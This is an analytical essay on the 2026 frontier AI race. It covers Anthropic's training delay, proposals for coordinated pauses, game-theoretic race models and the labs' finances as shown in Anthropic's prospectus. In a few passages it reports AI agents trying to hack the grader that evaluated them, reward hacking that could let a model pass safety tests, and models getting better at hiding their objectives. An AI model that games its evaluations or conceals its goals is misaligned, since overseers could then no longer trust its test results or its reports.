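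Anthropic acted without such a failure. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous amount of data. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to run it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes his view that six weeks is "very substantial" when US competitors are so close together.

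The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the delay to have much less effect on when the danger arrives. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's estimates for this delay and for waiting periods, during which a developer may not use a new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait, and Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. The group's estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and those for waiting periods assume that developers observe the waits throughout the period of rapid self-improvement.

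| Measure | What it postpones | Median postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 3.5 to 5 months |

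Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so its staff can presumably start in January with better methods than they would have had in November. A waiting period slows development more because it keeps each new model from speeding up work on its successor.

Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because Amodei counts how many weeks late one training run is, while Lifland estimates when AI becomes dangerous. But if Lifland is right, Anthropic has given up far less than six weeks of its research lead, even if its next product comes out six weeks late. The delay is then weaker evidence than it first appears that Anthropic is willing to sacrifice a lead. The delay may still have made the model safer, since better protection against theft is valuable however little time it adds. Another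 LessWrong commenter wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a convenient break between training runs. Embedded evaluators could help settle that question, because they can see a company's training plans.

A bigger obstacle is how much time careful work needs. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and Lifland thinks the work will take many years. A developer with a lead of a few months can't provide that much time, however responsible it is.

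### Asking everyone to slow down

By September the leading developers were asking for a slowdown that would apply to their rivals too. At a staff meeting, Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with other laboratories (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Amodei proposed limiting the pace of development among companies in democratic countries, then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He noted that some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult without government support.

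On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They said they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future (Faisal, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, 2026). They also argued that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

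The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had already rejected a pause in September. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, adding that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter. Amodei partly agrees, since he opposes stopping altogether and does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But Bessent was predicting how China would respond to an offer that the United States had not made. Lifland recommends making that offer. Under his plan, the United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. With a lead of 6 to 12 months, it could probably pause for a few months to learn China's intentions without falling behind.

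Some of those calling for restraint have also worked against it. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. If influence over policy is one reason to be at the front, a developer's lobbying matters as much as its chief executive's writing. Anthropic's position on audits is more consistent with its founding argument, because Amodei wants federal law to require them and to leave states free to go further in most areas.

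### A licence for anyone to race

Almost anyone can argue that they should lead because they are more careful than their rivals. Altman made this argument about Google, Bessent makes a version of it about China, and a Chinese developer could make it about the United States. Each developer judges its own carefulness, and those who overrate theirs have the most reason to enter. Good intentions do little to set a developer apart, since more than half of the projects in the 2020 census said they aimed to benefit humanity. OpenAI's promise to help a careful rival could have limited the number of competitors, but OpenAI decides which rivals count as careful, and in late November 2026 it was still competing with Anthropic.

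Even a developer that is as careful as it believes may be unable to tell whether its models are safe. OpenAI expects growing danger from reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards in training without doing what its developers intended. Amodei says the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hack the grader that evaluated them. A careful developer relies on tests more than a careless one does, and a model that has learned to fool graders may pass a safety test it should fail.

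The developers reply that stopping alone would only change who leads. In Dearnaley's example, a firm that withdraws gives up its chance of the 80% outcome and leaves the world with 60%. He therefore thinks it is rational for Anthropic to ask for a collective slowdown but refuse to stop alone, unless it concludes that disaster is otherwise inevitable. Amodei accepts a similar limit, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

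This is a reasonable answer to the demand that one company quit, but it does not show that the company has to lead. Amodei acknowledges that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not the leader. A close second could publish safety methods, compete for staff and study powerful models while doing less to hurry its rivals. But if the leader's AI began to improve itself quickly, the careful company might soon fall far behind.

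## The case that developers race even when they fear disaster

A careful developer that is falling behind can speed up by taking fewer precautions. If its rivals do the same, all of them may end up running risks that none of them wanted. Economists and philosophers have modelled when developers who understand the danger would still race. Their answers depend mostly on how much worse a disaster would be than coming second, and on how likely rivals are to hold back if one developer does.

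### How a close race erodes safety

Much of the later work builds on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published in a journal in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability, meaning how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster, however careful the losers were.

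Each team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". A team with an e of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an e of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Despite its name, e depends on how much a team fears disaster as well as on its hostility to rivals. If a team thinks a disaster would be ten times as bad as losing to a rival, both compared with winning, its e is 0.1.

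Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, e is 0.8, and the leader is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up can win by choosing a level just below 0.3. That gives it almost a 30% chance of a safe win, for an expected value of about 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it has a 50% chance of an outcome worth 0.2, for an expected value of 0.1. The runner-up therefore chooses the lower safety level, and a leader who anticipates this has to lower its own.

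The same comparison gives the leader's exact safety level. If that level is s and the leader's lead is Δ, undercutting is worth s − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). Undercutting is better whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety level at Δ/e, or at 1 if its lead is larger than e. With a lead of 0.2 and an e of 0.8, that level is 0.25. The runner-up could win by dropping its own safety level to 0.05, but that would be worth 0.05 to it, the same as letting the leader win. The leader wins the race and has a 75% chance of causing a disaster. Doubling its lead or halving e would cut the chance of disaster to 50%.

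If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, the average gap between the best two of n teams is 1/(n + 1). With an e of 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so the average risk is n/(n + 1), or 67% for two teams and 83% for five. These figures are not forecasts, since nobody knows how to measure real developers' capabilities on the same scale as their precautions. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 2 instead, leads would be larger, cutting safety would make less difference to who won, and the risk with two teams would fall to 42%. The risk is high even though every team in the model weighs the chance of disaster correctly.

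### When knowing more raises the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less about one another. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Range of capabilities and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
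| 0 to 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk of disaster is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities. In the top row, a team without this information can raise its chance of winning by one percentage point if it cuts its safety level by 0.01. But it has an even chance of winning anyway, in which case the cut only makes disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of 0.5. When capabilities range from 0 to 2, the same cut raises the chance of winning by only half a percentage point, and neither team thinks any cut is worthwhile. A leader who knows that a rival is just behind has more reason to cut safety, because a small cut by the rival would put it ahead.

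In the bottom row, full information is safer than knowing only one's own capability, so more knowledge is not always worse. A weak team has less reason to gamble when it can see that its rival is even weaker.

The teams in this model choose once and never see how the others respond. Real developers revise their plans every few weeks, which can reverse the effect of information. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Each knows that if it races ahead, the other will race too once it finds out. If a firm can keep a new AI system internal for a long time, it can build a lasting lead before its rival notices, so restraint is harder to sustain. Outside evaluators with access to internal systems would shorten that delay. The two-firm model seems closer to how today's laboratories behave, although the older result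 probably still applies to the last weeks of a close race, when there is no time to respond.

### The suicide region

In Armstrong's model, greater fear of disaster means a lower e and a safer race. David Tan, a finance researcher, thinks fear may not help at all. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026, first posted in December 2025) starts from the ordinary theory of investment. A firm facing an expensive, irreversible decision usually gains by waiting, because it may learn something that saves it from a mistake, and waiting is worth more when the possible mistake is worse. Tan argues that an AGI developer that waits could lose the whole prize to a rival and would still suffer if the rival's AGI went wrong.

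Suppose, using invented numbers, that two developers could each deploy AGI at a cost of $1 trillion, with an 80% chance of it going safely. If it does, the first to deploy gains $4 trillion and the other gains nothing. If it goes wrong, each loses $20 trillion. The first to deploy expects $3.2 trillion from the prize, less $4 trillion for the risk of disaster and $1 trillion in costs, a net loss of $1.8 trillion. The other expects to lose $4 trillion. Each would therefore rather deploy at a loss than let the other do it, though neither would lose anything if both held off.

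Both results include the same $4 trillion for the risk of disaster, so it doesn't affect the comparison. If a disaster cost each side $200 trillion instead, the first developer would expect to lose $37.8 trillion and the second $40 trillion, so going first would still be better by $2.2 trillion.

More generally, let V be the value of the prize, π the chance that AGI is safe, I the cost of deploying it and D each side's loss in a disaster. If the winner takes everything, going first beats coming second once V is above I/π, or $1.25 trillion in the example. Deploying is worthwhile in itself only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π, or $6.25 trillion. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because developers there deploy even though they expect a loss. A worse disaster makes the region larger, since the $200 trillion disaster raises the upper limit to $51.25 trillion and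 leaves the lower limit unchanged.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that decides not to strike first keeps the peace, at least for the moment, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason to wait.

The comparison changes if each developer thinks it is safer than its rival. Dearnaley's figures are again an 80% chance of safety for its own AI and 60% for anyone else's. If a disaster would cost $20 trillion, the expected loss from coming second is $8 trillion. Going first is then better by $6.2 trillion instead of $2.2 trillion. Tan calls the extra $4 trillion the "saviour premium". It equals the cost of disaster, D, multiplied by the difference between the two chances of safety, so the developers most afraid of disaster have the strongest reason to hurry.

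Tan's argument rests on a weak assumption about what the rival does while a developer waits. The size of the disaster is irrelevant to the decision only if waiting leaves its probability unchanged, but in Tan's own model the chance of safety rises as research continues. Suppose the rival also waits a year and the chance of safety reaches 90%. With the $20 trillion disaster, coming second then means an expected loss of $2 trillion, only slightly worse than the $1.8 trillion from deploying now. With the $200 trillion disaster, waiting is much better, because coming second means an expected loss of $20 trillion and deploying now means one of $37.8 trillion. The size of the disaster therefore matters if the rival might wait too, and Tan's result applies to a rival that will deploy as soon as a developer hesitates.

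### Why lesser disasters may not deter, and what liability could do

Some people who worry about AI expect a "warning shot", a serious accident short of extinction that would frighten everyone into cooperating. Tan's examples include a trading system that sets off a financial crash and a power-grid program that cuts electricity to hospitals. Such an accident might raise developers' estimate of the harm from a disaster (D), but in Tan's model this doesn't change the value at which they deploy. Developers who believe they are safer than their rivals would deploy even sooner.

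An accident might also teach developers that their systems are less safe than they believed. If the chance of safety in the example fell from 80% to 50%, the prize would have to be worth $2 trillion instead of $1.25 trillion before anyone deployed, because half the time there would be no prize. That would deter developers only a little. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 had a mixed effect. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra soon after its first pause, roughly as Tan would predict, but its chief executive also raised the idea of a joint pause.

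Tan thinks a warning shot would help mainly if it led governments to change developers' incentives, for instance by imposing a penalty on the developer that deploys an unsafe AGI but not on its rival. The penalty would then matter when a developer compares deploying with letting its rival deploy. The developer would have to hand over the money as collateral before deployment, and would lose it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. The money would be taken in advance because nobody would be left to collect a fine after an extinction. Collateral also gets around limited liability, since a developer that goes bankrupt has already paid.

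Tan's target for the collateral is 2D, twice what a disaster would cost each side, because a planner who cared about both sides would count both losses. In the example, the target is $40 trillion, and developers would not deploy unless the prize was worth at least $11.25 trillion. Tan admits that nobody could post that much for a global disaster and suggests that even partial collateral would help. But keeping a developer from deploying for the $4 trillion prize would still take about $11 trillion in collateral. For accidents that society would survive, D is smaller and the sums are more realistic.

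Sharing the prize would also make developers wait. If the second developer received 44% of it, the developers in the example would hold off until the prize was worth $11.25 trillion, even without collateral. With an even split, neither would have any reason to go first. Tan imagines a treaty that guarantees the second developer a share, but competition between sellers might also leave it with a good part of the market. The suicide region depends on the assumption that the second developer gets almost nothing.

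### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither defected. People who think a slowdown is hopeless often describe the AI race this way. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the RAND Corporation, shows that this description is right only if the shared risk is low enough.

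In one model, two countries choose between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating at the expense of safety. One of the two will certainly develop it. The country that develops it first gets A, and the other gets a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first drops to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe.

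Let A be 10, B be 2 and x be one in four. Two countries that hold back expect 6 each. A country that accelerates alone expects 8 − c and leaves the other with 4 − c, and if both accelerate, each expects 6 − c. With a low shared risk, where c is 1, one country's payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 6 | 3 |
| **Accelerate** | 7 | 5 |

Accelerating is better in both columns, so both countries accelerate and get 5, though they could have had 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 4, the payoffs are:

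| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 6 | 0 |
| **Accelerate** | 4 | 2 |

Each country now does best by doing what the other does, which makes this a coordination game. If the other country holds back, the risk of accelerating outweighs the better chance of coming first, but if the other accelerates, the best reply is still to accelerate. Both countries holding back and both accelerating are therefore stable outcomes. The game takes this form when c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before counting the risk, and equals 2 here.

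These tables also explain why Tan and RAND reach different conclusions. In the right-hand column, where the rival accelerates, raising c lowers both figures by the same amount, so the risk doesn't affect the choice, as in Tan's model. In the left-hand column, the risk arises only if the country itself accelerates. Tan defends considering only a rival who is already accelerating by arguing that the RAND model describes countries before a race begins, while the real race is under way. But developers that are already racing can still slow down, as Anthropic did in November 2026, so the assumption that a rival will keep accelerating is a prediction that could be wrong.

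A LessWrong post of August 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, goes further than RAND. Its author, a philosophy teacher, assigns a value of zero to a world in which nobody builds superintelligence and nothing changes. A country that builds it alone either wins, or loses control of it and causes doom. If its rivals hold back, building is therefore the worse choice when the chance of doom is above W/(W + D), where W is how good winning would be and D is how bad doom would be. That threshold is 50% if W and D are equal, 10% if doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

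The post responds to the writer Hunter Ash, who had argued that AGI can't be deterred like nuclear weapons. Ash pointed out that a country can build a bomb and not use it, but on the safety advocates' own view, building AGI and using it are the same act. A rival that built AGI in secret and kept control of it would win outright, with no retaliation possible, so Ash thought restraint made sense only if the chance of doom was well above 50%. The post replies that the harm from losing the race doesn't affect a country's best response to restraint, since a country whose rival holds back is in no danger of losing. This is correct, but it doesn't resolve Ash's worry about a rival that only pretends to hold back. The worse it is to lose, the more certain each side will want to be that the other is really holding back.

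How bad doom is compared with winning also depends on who is deciding. A commenter on the post noted that for a leader personally, superintelligence might be the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. Someone who thinks this way would put W much higher and accept a greater chance of doom than most of the people exposed to it would.

Others have also moved away from the prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a country's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that going fast is clearly good even for a selfish developer. Another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), is gloomier. It begins with a prisoner's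 dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, and finds that new weapons and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes make the situation worse. But it still concludes that cooperation could become possible once the model includes existential risks that build up over time.

### How much trust restraint needs

In a coordination game, each side's choice depends on what it expects from the other. In the RAND example, a country should hold back if it thinks the probability p that its rival will hold back is above 2/c, where a larger c means a worse disaster. With a c of 4, it needs to be more than 50% sure. With a c of 20, it needs to be only more than 10% sure, because even a small chance of avoiding such a disaster is worth more than a better chance of coming first. With a c of 1, no amount of trust is enough. Tan's rival is certain to go ahead, so p is zero and no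 disaster is large enough to justify holding back. When Scott Bessent said that the Chinese would not pause, he was in effect putting p close to zero. If p were 5%, c would have to be above 40 to justify holding back.

Leading developers have said that they would hold back if their competitors did. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he said, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. If they meant it, they see the race as a coordination game.

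Fudenberg and Koh then study two firms that are each unsure whether the other is rational or would never stop racing. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. If it is high, two rational firms almost always stop. In between, either can happen. Close monitoring doesn't always help, because a firm that will quickly learn when its rival stops may prefer to wait for that, and if both wait, neither stops. To help, monitoring has to be fast enough that each firm can stop first without giving up much.

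The RAND model assumes that one country's acceleration creates the whole risk and a second country's adds nothing. If a second reckless developer made a disaster much more likely, holding back could be the better choice even against a rival that races. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also allow for holding back against a rival that races. In their model, a state that races has a 15% chance of disaster if it wins, while a state that pauses to work on safety has none and can still come first. They measure the harm from a disaster on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Suppose two evenly matched states know fairly well what it takes to build superintelligence, and the loser gets nothing. By their formulas, both states race when the harm is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, racing and pausing are both stable. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever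 the other does. They also find a case in which the leader pauses but the laggard races on because it sees racing as its only chance.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern when the danger lasts for as long as capabilities are ahead of safety research. Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's profit by about 20% and cuts its rival's by about 10%, and safety research moves half as fast. If the risk of disaster while capabilities are ahead is constant and below 5% a year, the firms can't sustain a slowdown. Between 5% and 10%, they may settle into either racing or restraint. Above 10%, racing forever is no longer stable, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

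Money earned before AGI arrives can undo this. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to a series of rounds. AGI may arrive by chance in any round, and each country earns some return until it does. In the table where c is 4, if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, holding back together remains stable only if a country that accelerates earns no more than 0.22 extra per round. At a 1% chance per round, the limit falls to about 0.02, because the extra income lasts longer. AI companies already sell each new model, so a developer could fear disaster enough to hold back from AGI itself and still be unable to afford to slow down.

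The two countries in the RAND model also agree about the size of the risk, but real developers do not. Suppose one developer puts c at 1 and another puts it at 4. The first will accelerate whatever its rival does. The second would hold back if the first did, but it knows the first won't, so it accelerates too and, by its own estimate, ends up with 2 instead of 6.

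## The case for scale: large corporate laboratories

The case for large laboratories is that compute, money, staff and customers determine who builds AGI first, and that having any one of them makes the others easier to get. A lab with more compute can train bigger models and test more ideas at once. Researchers like to work where they can run large experiments, and investors prefer companies that have paying customers.

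### How revenue turns into better models

Customers' payments buy compute, which yields better models, which bring in more revenue to buy more compute. Anthropic tracks part of this cycle with "compute efficiency", its revenue divided by the cost of its compute. According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), the company earned about 67 cents per dollar of compute in the last quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

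If a lab earns r dollars for each dollar it spends on compute, and spends a fraction s of its revenue on compute the next quarter, its compute budget is multiplied by r × s every quarter. When r is 0.67, the budget would shrink by a third each quarter even if all the revenue went to compute, so investors have to make up the difference. When r is 2.08, the lab can keep its budget level by spending 48% of its revenue on compute, and can increase it by spending more.

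Size helps a lab because r tends to rise with sales. If r and s were the same, a lab a tenth of the size would grow just as fast. But r tends to rise because a lab trains a model once and can then sell it to any number of customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training costs $5 billion a quarter and serving customers costs 40 cents per dollar of sales. A lab with $10 billion of sales spends $9 billion on compute and earns $1.11 per dollar of compute. A lab with $50 billion of sales spends $25 billion and earns $2 per dollar.

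Compute can also do some of the work of staff. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A lab with spare compute could therefore do more research without hiring more people.

But the loop can stall when customers prefer a competitor's model, as happened to OpenAI and then Anthropic despite their large budgets. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, yet its president, Greg Brockman, said business had slowed in the first half of the year. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that growth picked up after the company launched a better model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June. Anthropic's revenue growth then slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic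 Files Its S-1*, connects this slowdown with problems in the quality of Anthropic's models, at a time when users disliked several versions of Opus and OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

### Rich parents and outside money

Google and Meta can pay for AI research with their advertising profits. Elon Musk's xAI is now part of SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company and depend on customers and outside investors.

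A lab with a rich parent company can survive a bad year as long as the parent's managers support it, and it does not have to persuade outside investors to buy its shares at a higher price every few months. But those managers can cut its budget for reasons unrelated to AI, and the parent's accounts may not show what the lab earns or spends. SpaceX is a less secure source of funding than Google because it has heavy capital spending of its own to finance.

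The labs' parent companies also sell compute to their rivals. Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It also rents SpaceX's Colossus data centres. When SpaceX disclosed the contract in May, the rent was $1.25 billion a month and either side could leave with 90 days' notice (inter.capital, *Meet the father of Claude*). Google and SpaceX therefore make money even when a competitor's model wins customers, while Anthropic depends on two companies that would benefit if it fell behind.

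OpenAI's accounts show how much outside money a lab can need. A journalist reported its audited figures for 2025, and the Financial Times verified the reporting. According to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, or $2.60 spent for every dollar earned. Nearly half of those costs went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier.

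Investors were still willing to pay more for OpenAI. In November 2026 it reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and could raise up to $9 billion more in the same round. At that valuation, $11 billion buys a little under 1% of the company. Deutscher puts OpenAI's net revenue at $50 billion a year at the end of September, 77% more than a year earlier. To give investors a 10% annual return on $1.25 trillion, OpenAI would need a profit of $125 billion a year, two and a half times that revenue. The price makes sense only if sales grow several times over, or if the company has a fair chance at something like the prize that an AGI would bring.

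### What Anthropic sold to the public

Before a company can sell shares to the public in the United States, it must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator. Anthropic published the first version of its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later. On 17 November, it offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The next day it sold 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026).

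Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most in history, and the shares opened at $111.50, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). They rose as high as $114.99, which briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, and closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). By proportion, the closing price implies a valuation of roughly $1.7 trillion, well above OpenAI's. That is about 25 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, almost the same multiple that OpenAI's investors paid.

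The table gives Anthropic's results for 2026. The first-quarter figures come from subtracting the second quarter from the half-year totals.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | loss of $1.7 billion | about −12% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | profit of $1.0 billion | 19% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | loss of $0.6 billion | 15% |

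The adjusted margin leaves out some costs, mainly share-based pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. This makes the company look somewhat better than it should, because paying staff in shares reduces other owners' stakes. The third-quarter loss also reflects $5 billion of compute that Anthropic rented because demand had outgrown what it had reserved. It rented this compute on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under long ones.

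Anthropic's net losses look far worse, but they are a poor measure of the business. It lost $42 billion in 2025, including a $34 billion accounting charge, according to Dina (2026) in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. In the first half of 2026 it lost about $80 billion, again mostly because of such a charge. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the shares it owed, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash over the same six months. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

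Buyers of the shares got little control. One special share gives a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board. Anthropic says the trustees have no financial interest in the company. Neither the founders' special share nor the trust's carries any right to profits. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' returns against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Mowshowitz points out that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left.

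### What it told them about the danger

Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus to risks, whereas SpaceX used 38 of more than 250 (Ortutay, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, 2026). Some of the warnings, such as those about competition and regulation, would be familiar to any investor. But Anthropic also wrote that people inside and outside the company worry that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It warned that AI systems could take harmful actions at scale without human intervention, and conceded that its safeguards "are incomplete" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Its models have become better at hiding their objectives, which may reduce its ability to measure whether they behave as intended.

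The prospectus's warning to investors about competition matters most for the race. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's business plan depends on "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, Anthropic thinks that staying in business requires the development safety researchers fear most.

In the November amendment, Anthropic wrote that, on its internal estimates, it might "imminently" meet its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The threshold is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it sets for itself. According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), the estimate concerned the next generation of models, and the company believed that no current model had met the threshold. Anthropic also admitted that it had been slow to notice large accelerations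 in its research and might be again. It was considering a policy change that would keep humans in control of frontier development.

None of this put buyers off. They took more shares than Anthropic had planned to sell, at a price above the top of its range. Some may have dismissed the warnings as legal caution or as advertising for a powerful product. But a buyer who believed all of them could still have bought, because shareholders have limited liability. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

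Mowshowitz makes the opposite complaint, that Anthropic played down the danger. The company mentions existential risk only briefly in its prospectus, and in the passive voice. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, but a reader of the prospectus's risk pages might not guess that he considers the risk that high.

### Why outsiders believe a large laboratory

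Many projects have said they are building AGI, and outsiders need a way to tell which of them could. Paying customers are the most common evidence. At the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the previous year, up from 950 a year earlier. About 250 had spent more than $10 million. The company reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. A bank that spends $10 million a year on a model has probably tried it on its own work, and would not keep spending more because of a good demonstration. This is strong evidence that the models are useful, but much weaker evidence that the same company can build AGI.

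Tests by outsiders help compare labs. Anthropic itself announced its record score on the Remote Labor Index, and a company can choose which results to announce. Epoch AI's trials on its own office tasks are therefore more convincing, even though the results were less flattering.

Outsiders can verify some results without a trusted tester. A lab can publish a mathematical proof in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check that each step follows from the ones before. Anyone, including a rival, can rerun the check. If mathematicians had long failed to prove the theorem, the lab has shown that its system, alone or with its staff, can do something new. Outsiders cannot tell from the check how much the staff contributed or how many attempts failed first. They also cannot tell how well the system does work where nobody can define a correct answer so exactly.

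An outside accountant checks whether the revenue and debts in a company's annual statements are real, and investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so a company has reason to disclose things there that it would leave out of a press release. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that lower prices had reduced its growth in third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. But the quarterly figures were unaudited, and the cover of the prospectus warns that the SEC has not judged whether the document is accurate. An accountant can confirm what Anthropic earned in 2025 but cannot confirm that its next model will speed up research. IT之家 notes that sceptics treat that claim as a sales pitch.

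Small and secretive developers could publish a proof or let outsiders test their models, but they usually lack many large customers. A covert programme could not have that many without revealing itself.

### Bills that need growth

The largest weakness is that a lab has to reserve compute years before it knows what it will sell. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion after the first filing. The amended prospectus gives $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) breaks the total down:

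| Part of the commitments | Amount |
|---|---|
| Due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 (included in the next row) | $69.8 billion |
| Due by the end of 2030 | about $447.5 billion |
| Due later, nearly all by 2045 | about $447.9 billion |
| Portion of the total that Anthropic can end, or that depends on conditions | about $213.8 billion |
| Further compute payments expected, outside the total | $150 billion to $175 billion |

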